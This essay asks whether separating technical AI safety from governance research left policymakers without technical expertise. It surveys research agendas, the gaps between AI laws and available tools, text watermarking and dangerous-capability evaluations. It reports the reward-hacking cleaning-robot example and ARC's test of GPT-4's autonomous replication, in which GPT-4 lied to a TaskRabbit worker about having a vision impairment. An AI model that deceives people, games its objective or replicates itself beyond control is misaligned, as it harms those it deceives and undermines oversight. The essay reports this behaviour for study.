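# Did separating technical AI safety from governance research leave policymakers short of technical expertise?

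## Two research communities and the charge that their separation was costly

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems behave safely. Governance researchers study the laws, institutions, norms and agreements that constrain how people develop and use AI. Both fields grew from the mid-2010s, and many people in them shared a concern about very capable future systems, but the two groups mostly worked in different organisations and on different research agendas. Critics have since argued that this separation delayed technical work that governments turned out to need and left officials without technical advice.

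Reward hacking is a standard example of a problem in technical safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it cannot see through. It would then meet the objective its designers wrote without doing what they wanted. Technical safety researchers look for ways to design or train systems that avoid this behavior.

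Governance researchers start with the people and institutions around AI systems. In 2019, GovAI, a research centre with roots in Oxford, worked on subjects including export controls, AI standards and American public opinion about AI. Researchers who study export controls ask whether a state can keep a technology from its rivals, and how much doing so would harm its own industry. They need some knowledge of the technology to answer this, but they don't answer it by training models.

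Technical AI governance lies between the two and consists of technical analysis and tools that support AI governance. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (Mauricio, 2022) gives the speculative example of fitting network switches in data centres with devices that identify especially large training runs. These devices would let a regulator enforce a rule that applies only to training runs above a certain size, but they would not make the models safer.

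Three terms recur in the dispute. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Verification means checking that a developer or a state keeps to a rule or agreement without relying on its word. Older technical papers use "verification" to mean a mathematical proof that a system has certain formal properties.

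### How the early agendas divided the work

The agendas of 2014 to 2016 gave most of their space to technical problems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named three challenges in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Their six research topics ranged from decision theory to the learning of values, and none concerned states, companies or law. Taylor et al. (2016) added eight more areas, all about aligning advanced machine-learning systems. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on policy, but they mentioned it only near the end of their paper, as one of six related topics alongside privacy and fairness.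 The broadest of these documents, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first appeared in 2015 and accompanied an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. It did cover policy and gave a whole part to law and ethics, but placed that part under short-term priorities, with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Its long-term priorities, for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, were verification (in the older sense), validity, security and control, all of which were problems for computer scientists.

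Some of the separation was deliberate. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, Freitas-Groff (2017) reported that the predominant view among people working on AI safety was that only research was useful for the time being and even outreach to elites should wait. One reason Freitas-Groff collected was that nobody yet knew how to program a safe AI, so there was little to ask a government for. This was a reasonable position in 2017, but it assumes that safety researchers would have nothing to offer until they had a method for building safe systems. Researchers can develop ways to test a system, or to measure the computation that went into it, without such a method.

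The division also shaped what people read. When the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest, covered GovAI's annual report for 2019, Rohin Shah called governance papers "quite illuminating" on how technical work was meant to affect the world. Shah still usually did not highlight them, because the newsletter was aimed at people trying to solve technical alignment. This was a sensible editorial policy, but it meant that a technical researcher could follow the field closely and see little governance research.

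### Early statements of the charge

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked in an online discussion who was thinking about global coordination on AI. Dai observed that many technical researchers no longer aimed at a full solution, but wanted partial solutions that would buy time, or that would help only if the world coordinated better than it did then. If so, somebody needed to work on that coordination.

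Dai then gained access to a sample of unpublished documents by governance researchers, and found that they all seemed to assume a developer could build AI that was both safe and competitive by investing a reasonable amount in safety. On that assumption, the main task of governance is to prevent a race to the bottom, in which developers underinvest in safety to get ahead. Dai saw a disconnect with technical researchers, who were by then discussing the worse possibility that no feasible investment would be enough, and that the world would at some point have to agree to slow, limit or stop the development of AI.

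Two participants replied that this matched their impression, though one made an exception for the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Dai suspected that some technical researchers kept their doubts private, and that governance researchers would dismiss the few who spoke up as outliers. One participant had a very different impression, but thought that they and Dai could not settle the question without discussing particular people. Another, who placed themselves midway between Dai and the typical governance researcher, gave rough odds: 10 per cent for transformative general AI within 20 years, 6 per cent for a version that resists correction, and 5 per cent for cooperation on the scale that Dai had in mind. Given these odds, the participant was content for a fair share of governance researchers to keep working on milder and more likely measures, which would also build their credibility.

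That reply suggests that poor communication was not the whole explanation, since its writer knew the technical argument and still disagreed with Dai about probabilities and tactics. Dai's evidence was also limited to a small sample that nobody else in the discussion could check. Public material does fit the description, however. In slides for machine-learning researchers at the NIPS conference, Dafoe, the political scientist who led GovAI, presented the problem as one of "corner-cutting" and quoted Demis Hassabis of DeepMind on the danger of a race in which "safety gets cut".

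Dai complained that governance researchers were planning around too hopeful a picture of the technical problem. The later and more common complaint is that nobody was doing some of the necessary work. Mauricio wrote in a September 2022 post that people who wanted to improve the course of AI tended to see two options, technical work on alignment and non-technical work on governance, and overlooked technical work in governance. The post lists engineering that would make rules enforceable, information security, forecasting, the development of technical standards, and advice to policymakers and researchers on all of these.

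*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* also cites one involved expert's estimate that 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing this work with a focus on especially large-scale risks from AI. In April 2023, an update in AI Safety Fundamentals' edition raised the guess to between 18 and 25, largely because ARC Evals had been hiring for evaluations and Epoch for forecasting. Five or fewer people were still doing technical work on hardware.

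These figures leave out a significantly larger number of people who did similar work because of other concerns, and a government that wants to audit an AI system can learn from those people too. The figures also do not show why the number was so low. GovAI, a leading centre for governance research, had a core team of only 7 researchers in 2019, with 16 affiliates and collaborators, so one would expect few people in any branch of the subject, whether or not the technical researchers were working elsewhere.

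According to a note at the top of a later revision of Mauricio's post, the 2022 version missed or under-emphasised several categories, including model evaluations. The original mentioned software for auditing models only as one item in a list. So even someone looking directly for the missing technical work in 2022 did not see how large a part of it evaluations would become. Anyone who blames researchers for not starting in 2017 should consider how hard the need was to foresee.

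David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, put the charge to the technical side in a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Krueger told an audience of safety researchers that almost all of the technical work people usually discuss fell into a single category, and that they should be doing "a lot more work that's trying to support governance". Krueger argued, largely on economic grounds, that solving alignment would not be enough because developers would still lack the incentive to pay for safety. Safety is expensive and a common good, and a developer who deploys a useful but untrustworthy system collects the profit while everyone shares the risk. Krueger also said that researchers on the fairness and ethics of AI had much of the relevant expertise, but that nobody in the safety community, as far as Krueger could tell, understood that field very well.

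*Techies Wanted*, a career guide written after the failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, makes the most direct claim about policymakers. It complains that policy proposals were vague. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, told agencies to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, but it remained unclear what these should contain. The guide also complains that influential policymakers did not know basic facts, such as how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model a little further. In one anecdote, a policymaker did not know that fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of the compute of the original training, and came to favour restrictions on releasing certain models openly after learning this. The story is second-hand and names nobody, so it is weak evidence, but it describes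 the kind of event that the charge requires, in which the lack of one technical fact kept a policymaker from changing position.

### Where the two groups overlapped

The separation was never complete. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which housed GovAI in its early years, published an agenda that divided governance research into three clusters: the "technical landscape", politics, and the design of ideal institutions. The first covered the inputs, possibilities and constraints of AI, so governance researchers counted technical understanding as part of their field, at least on paper. The two groups also met. The list of names in Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a report on coordination between great powers, includes people from MIRI and the AI company GoodAI as well as from three institutes that study catastrophic risks.

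Joint authorship is better evidence than attendance, because co-authors have to agree on a text. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, joined Dafoe and others in writing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals and states might exploit the technology. Two years later Dafoe, Krueger and many others co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how developers can make claims that outsiders can check. That subject is close to the technical governance work whose absence Mauricio regretted in 2022.

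The 2015 research priorities document contains early versions of both later complaints. Russell and colleagues put "verifiability of compliance" first in a list of criteria for judging a policy. They also wrote that governments would need to decide how to bring the relevant expertise to bear on autonomous vehicles and weapons, and mentioned two possible answers, a panel of professionals and academics and a proposed Federal Robotics Commission. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, ends with a section on policy and collaboration. The leading figures of technical safety research had therefore written about the need seven years before Mauricio's post. However, the priorities document covers compliance in a few words in a list, while formal verification has several paragraphs and its own literature.

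This suggests two groups who knew each other, and sometimes wrote together, but usually worked on different problems. The gap has since narrowed, at least in the advice that newcomers receive. *Building technology to drive AI governance* is written for technical people who care about governance and think they must choose between alignment research and moving into policy. It recommends building tools for oversight. *Technical governance*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, now recommends the field as a career. It adds that candidates need not work at the frontier of research, because being able to explain technical ideas to non-experts often matters more.

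### The charge as an argument

Spelled out, the charge has four premises:

1. Technical safety researchers and governance researchers formed separate communities.
2. Their separation delayed particular pieces of technical work.
3. The delay left officials short of tools or advice when they needed them.
4. Officials made worse decisions because of it.

All four have to be true of the same piece of work. Showing that one tool came late and that officials made a bad decision about something else does not establish the charge. The charge can therefore be right about evaluations, for example, and wrong about verification.

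The first premise is true, with the exceptions above. The second is much harder to establish because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Work can come late because the field is small, because people judge it premature, as they told Freitas-Groff in 2017, or because the systems it concerns do not exist yet. Any of these could have caused the same delay in a single community. The fourth premise faces a different difficulty, since officials can have a good tool and decline to use it, and some observers hold that the real shortage was of political will.

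The third premise conflates two shortages that need different remedies. In a shortage of tools, nobody has developed the method, such as a reliable test for a dangerous capability or an agreed way to count training compute. In a shortage of people, the method exists, but the ministry employs nobody who can apply it or tell a good test from a bad one. The second shortage calls for in-house expertise, meaning technical staff whom a public body employs itself, rather than advice from companies, contractors or academics. *Position Paper* (2024), a comparison of AI laws with the technical tools they presuppose, contains separate appeals for technical research and for expertise inside governing institutions. *Techies Wanted* has a similar division between research directions and careers.

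The separation could more easily explain a shortage of tools than a shortage of advisers. Researchers make the tools, so a badly organised research community could plausibly delay them, but researchers do not run government recruitment. The policymaker in the anecdote about fine-tuning needed an adviser rather than new research, since anyone who trained models could have supplied the fact. The separation might still have contributed by leaving few people who understood both AI and government, but that link is weaker and less direct.

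For the tools, the test is to take three kinds of technical work, namely evaluations for dangerous capabilities, the counting of training compute and the verification of limits on AI development, and to put the same four questions to each:

- Who did the work first, and when?
- When did a government need it?
- Could anyone have done it sooner?
- Would having it sooner have changed a decision?

The answer to the first question alone can count against the charge. If technical safety researchers began the work on their own initiative, well before anyone in government asked for it, then the separation did not hold it back much. If the first people to do the work came from neither community, the separation may be irrelevant. The answer to the second question gives a date to compare with the first. A tool that was available before any official wanted it was not late, even if few people worked on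 it.

The third question guards against hindsight. Nobody could measure how much a language model helps with a dangerous task before there were models able to help, and reorganising the research community would not have changed that. A long delay would be harder to excuse for a method that needed only public data and arithmetic. The fourth question is the most demanding, because answering yes requires identifying a decision that officials took or put off and showing that the missing tool was the reason.

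## A 2024 comparison of AI laws with the tools they assumed

The comparison of AI laws mentioned above is a position paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared technical requirements in policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time. The paper covers shortages of both tools and people.

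The comparison covered five documents. The European one was the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the Council approved in May 2024. The American ones were President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding statement of principles from 2022. The Chinese ones were the 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and other generated content. The comparison grouped the requirements under four headings: data, compute, models, and user interaction and output.

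### Gaps under the four headings

The AI Act requires the datasets behind high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have "appropriate statistical properties", with particular attention to bias. An engineer checking this needs a definition of fairness. A hiring system could be considered fair if it recommends men and women at the same rate, or if it makes the same proportion of mistakes about each, but a system can meet one definition without meeting the other. Reuel and colleagues found no universally accepted way of turning fairness into a technical specification. More research can clarify what each definition implies, but the choice between them is partly moral and political, so technical work alone will not settle it.

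For compute, the gap is in enforcement. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can comply because they know how much compute they used, but regulators had no way to check whether someone was training a large model without reporting it.

For models, the largest gap was in evaluations, which the AI Act and the executive order both required even though no test existed for many risks. A less familiar gap concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The executive order required developers of powerful models to report who possessed the weights and which physical and digital security measures protected them. Reuel and colleagues pointed out that companies had struggled to prevent leaks. They added that neither marking the weights so that a leaked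 copy can be traced nor building "self-destructing" models that resist adaptation to harmful tasks was ready for use. However, the order required only a report, so a company with imperfect security could still comply. The missing tools therefore limited the rule's benefits but did not make it unworkable.

The executive order called for standards and techniques for authenticating content and for labelling and detecting synthetic content. Content can be labelled with a watermark, a signal that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Reuel and colleagues reported significant progress on watermarks, but found that detecting generated content without one remained difficult in every medium. They count this as a gap between policy and research, although here the order directed the government to identify existing tools and support the development of more, rather than assuming the tools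 were ready.

### The case for technical staff

According to the paper, the shortage of people matters because governing bodies need technical expertise for three tasks. The first is setting priorities, much as central banks rely on economists before changing interest rates. The second is turning a policy into requirements that developers can follow, for example by deciding which systems count as high-risk. The third is enforcing those requirements, because officials who do not know how developers work will find it hard to challenge what developers say about their own systems.

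The example for the second task comes from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of a piece of flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX, so the software received a low-risk classification and escaped closer scrutiny. It later played a part in two fatal crashes. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed.

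This is a good example of the harm a technical misunderstanding can cause, but the regulator already employed engineers and lacked people who understood one particular system well enough. An AI regulator could likewise hire many machine-learning graduates and still misclassify a model because its developer had not shared the relevant details, so technical staff need access and time as well as training.

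Reuel and colleagues also want academics and civil society to take a larger part in writing standards, so that less of the expertise comes from industry. Regulators often leave the details of a rule to standard-setting organisations, which depend heavily on contributions from the industry concerned. This does little harm when everyone wants the same thing, such as devices that work together, but it is riskier when the standard determines what a company must spend on compliance.

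### Whether the separation caused the gaps

The evidence for the two shortages is uneven. Reuel and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how prepared governments are to govern AI. They instead offer figures on where American AI graduates go to work, and cite other authors who worry about recruitment in the United States, Britain and Germany. This evidence makes a staff shortage plausible but does not measure it.

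The evidence on tools is better because each example pairs a quoted requirement with published research on the limits of the relevant method, but the authors chose the examples themselves. They describe their reading as systematic, yet don't count the requirements that existing tools could meet, so a reader cannot tell what share of the requirements the gaps affect. They were also trying to recruit researchers to the field, and end with a list of ways to join it.

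Even if the gaps were as wide as the paper suggests, that would not show that the separation between technical safety research and governance research caused them. Reuel and colleagues discuss a different and much larger division, between AI researchers in general and governments. Several of the gaps they describe also fall outside what safety and governance researchers mostly worked on. Fairness and privacy each have their own research literature, and it is hard to see how closer ties between groups such as MIRI and GovAI would have produced an agreed definition of fairness.

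One gap existed even though it fell within technical safety research. China's provisions on recommendation algorithms require companies to keep their systems oriented towards "mainstream values" and to stop the spread of negative information. A company that wants a language model to follow such a rule needs a way to hold it to chosen values. Reuel and colleagues mention Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model on a written list of principles, but note that such methods are far from perfect and that users can circumvent them. Technical safety researchers had worked on this problem for years but had not produced a reliable tool because the problem is hard.

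The charge best fits the gaps in evaluations for dangerous capabilities and checks on large training runs, since both communities had a stake in these tools. The position paper shows that the tools were inadequate in 2024, but it does not cover who had worked on them or when.

### A catalogue of the missing work

The promised research agenda, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), appeared within weeks and was revised in 2025. It sets out the field's unsolved problems. Its 33 authors include several GovAI researchers and machine-learning researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Most did not necessarily endorse every part of it, but the author list is further evidence that the separation had narrowed by then.

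They give technical work three functions in governance:

- It can identify where a government should step in. Someone who follows progress in video generation can warn of convincing deepfakes before they spread.
- It can inform a choice between policies. Whether a government should make developers register their models or merely disclose facts about them may depend on technical details.
- It can enhance the options available. If auditors had a reliable way to test a model without seeing its inner workings, a regulator could require outside audits that developers would otherwise resist.

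The catalogue is a table. Its columns are targets, the parts of an AI system that a government might want to influence, and its rows are capacities, the things someone needs to be able to do to those parts. Each cell gives one open problem.

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Identifying problematic data | Telling AI training from other workloads | Reliable evaluations | Measuring effects on society |
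| Access | Letting outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Providing computing power to researchers | Letting outsiders study models | Access to records of use |
| Verification | Proving which data trained a model | Proving where a chip is | Proving a model's properties | Identifying AI-generated content |
| Security | Preventing extraction of training data | Tamper-resistant hardware | Preventing theft of models | Detecting attacks on a system |

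Two further capacities apply to every column: translating policy goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the AI industry as a whole.

The problems in the cell where assessment meets data vary in difficulty. A developer who wants to remove problematic material from a dataset can find social security numbers with simple pattern matching, because they have a fixed format. Copyrighted material is harder to find, because deciding how much similarity amounts to infringement requires legal judgement. A regulator without access to the dataset must infer its contents from the model's behaviour, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues consider the existing methods for this unreliable. Deletion can also do harm in a dataset like LAION-5B, a large image dataset that consists of links to images rather than the images themselves. If its maintainers deleted the links to illegal pictures, anyone could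 find those pictures by comparing the old version with the new one.

Even if an auditor has inspected a dataset and found nothing wrong with it, the developer might have trained the model on a different one. The cell where verification meets data covers this problem. Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol in 2023 that would let a developer prove that a given dataset had produced a given set of weights. According to Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, the protocol has three weaknesses. A developer could add a small amount of harmful data without being detected, the protocol does not work when the training data is not fully known in advance, and the developer has to show the checker its data, code and weights, which are often its most valuable secrets.

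The agenda excludes technical work that directly improves the safety or performance of AI systems. By that standard, some of the gaps listed in the earlier paper fall outside technical governance. Reuel, Soder and colleagues had included the lack of a robust method for stopping language models from making things up, and the unreliable control of a model's values. Those are defects of the systems, and a government would still have faced them however many technical governance researchers it employed.

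### Watermarking two years later

The cell on AI-generated content is a good test of how quickly such a gap can close. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues called such requirements "currently unrealizable". The duty still took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

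Text is the hardest medium to watermark because a sentence has less room for a hidden signal than an image does. Anthropic explains its method in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often has several equally good candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it could write "overcast" or "grey". Normally it uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, the company uses a secret key and the preceding words to determine the choice. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage contains more of the tokens favoured by the key than chance would produce.

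Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind watermarking method on which Anthropic's is based. They could not test a commercial system, so they used the public version of the method on two openly available models. They generated answers to 500 questions and solutions to 364 programming problems, with and without the watermark. The watermark affected prose no more than rerunning the same model with a different random seed did. On code, one model's success rate was essentially unchanged, and the other's fell from 63.8 to 60.7 per cent.

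Detection worked much less well. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked passages, the detector caught 39 per cent of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and between 56 and 59 per cent of those twice as long. On code it did barely better than chance. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with or without the watermark, because the model had so few free choices. Nemecek and colleagues used a simpler detector than the best one available, and a company with a better detector or a stronger watermark setting might get better results. But the weakness on code follows from how the method works, and Anthropic also says that code generally carries less of a watermark.

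Some limits will remain however good the detector becomes. Paraphrasing with a second model greatly weakens the signal. Each key identifies only one company's text, and no shared detector exists. Content without a watermark is as hard to identify as before. Detecting a watermark also shows only that a model contributed to the text, not that it was the author. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press officers who only use Claude to clean up a human draft could get it marked as AI text. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves few of Claude's own words to mark.

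The gap has therefore narrowed considerably since 2024 but has not closed. The history of the method does not fit well with the claim that separating technical safety from governance research left policymakers short of expertise. Anthropic traces this family of watermarks to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI. Google had put SynthID-Text into its Gemini products by 2024, so technical researchers had a workable method well before the European duty applied. OpenAI had also built a text watermark, but by 2024 it had decided not to release it, partly because users could remove it and partly because the burden of detection might fall on people writing in a second language. Inventing the method earlier would not have changed that decision.

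Images show the same pattern. Image watermarks are more robust than text watermarks, yet *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found that only a few of 50 widely used image generators had robust ones, though the largest providers had some protection. The law then changed the incentives. Around 190 organisations signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, and Anthropic says it watermarks to comply with the AI Act. A legislature that asks for slightly more than current tools can deliver may therefore get those tools used. The position paper tends to obscure this possibility by describing law as outrunning research.

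The Commission also had technical advice on this subject. Independent experts drew up the code (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Their co-chairs included Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics, and Dino Pedreschi, a professor of computer science. Both publicly defended watermarking against the complaint that it spoils the text (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). This expertise came from universities rather than the Commission's own staff, but it was available when the Commission needed it.

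Nemecek and colleagues argue that the remaining problem is a lack of access and institutions. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot identify a user. But a company that secretly gave each customer a different key could trace a text to its source by finding which key matched, and no outside experiment would reveal this. Detecting it would require an inspection of how the company manages its keys, and no accredited body exists to do that. Other evidence would be easy to supply, such as matched samples of output with and without the watermark, which require little more than changing a setting.

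### Standards and bias rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems fared worse. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) the European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They cited the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected, along with missing guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities. Their reasons appear in full in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

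This strongly supports the position paper, because legislators postponed a major set of duties and said themselves that the technical documents needed for compliance were not ready. It gives less support to the charge against the two research communities, because industry has a large role in the committees that write the standards, and member states are responsible for setting up their own authorities. The high-risk rules also cover matters such as hiring and access to public services, which early agendas for technical safety research barely touched.

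The same regulation eased one difficulty over bias. To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer usually needs data on ethnicity, which European law tightly restricts. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, and the amendment extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems. Part of the gap in 2024 was therefore a legal obstacle that only legislators could remove. Even with permission to use the data, it remains unclear which definition of fairness a developer should apply.

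### Objections to relying on technologists

Some critics think governments already listen to technical people too much. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in the US, made this argument in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023). He pointed out that 22 of the 26 members of the White House's advisory committee on AI were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. His main example is a task force on a proposed national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, although the proposal rested on an economic claim, that the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI. Their 104-page report describes the resource in detail but devotes two paragraphs to the underlying problem.

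According to Mittelsteadt, market research suggests that this problem mostly does not exist, but that is contested. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues cite one study in which most academics did not consider computing power their main constraint, and several others in which unequal access limited what academics could contribute. Either way, the task force should have examined the question, and an economist would have been more likely to insist that it do so.

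One objection is that governments can end up deferring to technologists because they employ too few of them. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on institutions for AI governance, argues that a body unable to check claims about what is technically possible gives influence to others. The senators who looked to Sam Altman of OpenAI for solutions in May 2023 were in roughly that position, and in-house staff could have told them which of his proposals were feasible. But a shortage of technologists does not explain what went wrong with the task force, whose members had plenty of technical knowledge but worked on the wrong question. Mittelsteadt accepts that most governance bodies have too little technical capacity, but objects to filling the top posts with technologists alone.

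Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, two professors at Edinburgh, raised a related objection when the British government was rapidly recruiting AI researchers before its 2023 safety summit. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they recall that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, so women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, were inaccurate for patients with darker skin and missed dangerous cases during the Covid pandemic. Vallor and Luger also ask which technical expert is qualified to decide what harm is "significant", or whose values an AI system should follow.

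The two product failures are slightly awkward examples of the need for other disciplines, since engineers could have discovered both by testing on a wider range of people. But the engineers needed someone to tell them that the range mattered. Vallor and Luger add that some of the most useful tools for checking AI systems, including algorithmic audits, came from teams that combined computer scientists with social scientists and philosophers. If they are right, this is modest evidence for the charge, because it suggests that researchers who work across such divisions produce tools that governments can use.

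The two sides are closer on the main point than their titles suggest. Vallor and Luger have no doubt that the British government needs a great deal of technical expertise. Reuel, Soder and colleagues reject purely technical solutions, call many decisions about AI value-laden, and want lawyers and social scientists involved. They disagree about which experts a government with a limited number of posts should hire first, and the position paper does not try to answer that.

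## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

Evaluations for dangerous capabilities provide evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or operate outside human control. If separating technical safety from governance research delayed any tool that governments needed, these evaluations are a likely example.

### From a threat to a decision

Testers start by naming a threat, such as a model that copies itself onto computers its developer does not control, earns money, and rents computing power for more copies. They have studied this threat from the beginning. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called the abilities involved "autonomous replication and adaptation".

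Letting a model attempt all of this would be reckless. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned that a poorly managed test could end with the model spreading. Testers therefore use tasks that represent parts of the threat. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes that model's tests and safeguards, lists several such tasks. In one, the model had access to a cloud computing account and had to install an openly available language model there to answer requests. A model that cannot do this is unlikely to be able to install and run a copy of itself.

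Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They give it tools, vary the prompts, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. Otherwise, they may mistake a poor prompt for a lack of ability. Repeated attempts can matter a great deal. GPT-4o solved 95 per cent of the problems in OpenAI's research coding interview when it had 100 tries at each and needed only one success.

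GPT-4o completed some of the smaller steps but none of the replication tasks in 100 trials. It also failed all 10 trials on machine-learning tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models.

Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold, a level of capability at which it has said it will act. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and the higher threshold, CB-2, covers help with making new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its other recent models.

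### How much a score of zero proves

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which n failures in a row would have a 5 per cent chance. For 60 failures, solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 4.9 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

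Sixty failures in a row are good evidence against a success rate well above 5 per cent, but not against a rate of 0.5 per cent. A model with that rate would fail all 60 attempts about 74 per cent of the time, since 0.995⁶⁰ is about 0.74. Over 1,000 attempts, it would have about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% fails every time |
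|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

By this calculation, the upper bound on GPT-4o's success rate is about 3 per cent for replication, after 100 failures, and 26 per cent for METR's tasks, after 10 failures. These bounds are too low, because the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and equally hard. If a broken tool or a misleading instruction makes a model fail once, it will probably make the model fail every time, so repeated trials add little evidence.

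Whether a rate of one in 200 matters depends on the threat. Someone using a model to send fraudulent emails can try thousands of times at almost no cost, while someone following its instructions in a laboratory loses materials and time with every failure and risks being discovered. A sensible threshold therefore has to account for how often an attacker could try again, as well as what the model can do.

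### Who built the practice

Researchers tested language models for general knowledge, bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text before they tested them for dangerous capabilities. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wrote that very few evaluations deliberately targeted extreme risks, by which they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

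The organisation that did most to change this came out of technical safety research. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group led by Paul Christiano, worked on alignment theory. In 2022 it hired Beth Barnes and set up ARC Evals to explore independent testing of the most advanced models, according to the announcements in *ARC Evals is now METR*. Barnes also had a technical background. Her METR staff profile, *Beth Barnes*, mentions forecasting progress in deep learning with DeepMind's chief scientist, and work at OpenAI that included checking code models for misalignment before release.

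OpenAI gave ARC access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating.

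The test became famous for one exchange, in which GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that a human had suggested and helped with the steps that led to the exchange. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie, but not that it could plan such an operation alone.

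ARC's test also had two gaps, which OpenAI acknowledged. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests.

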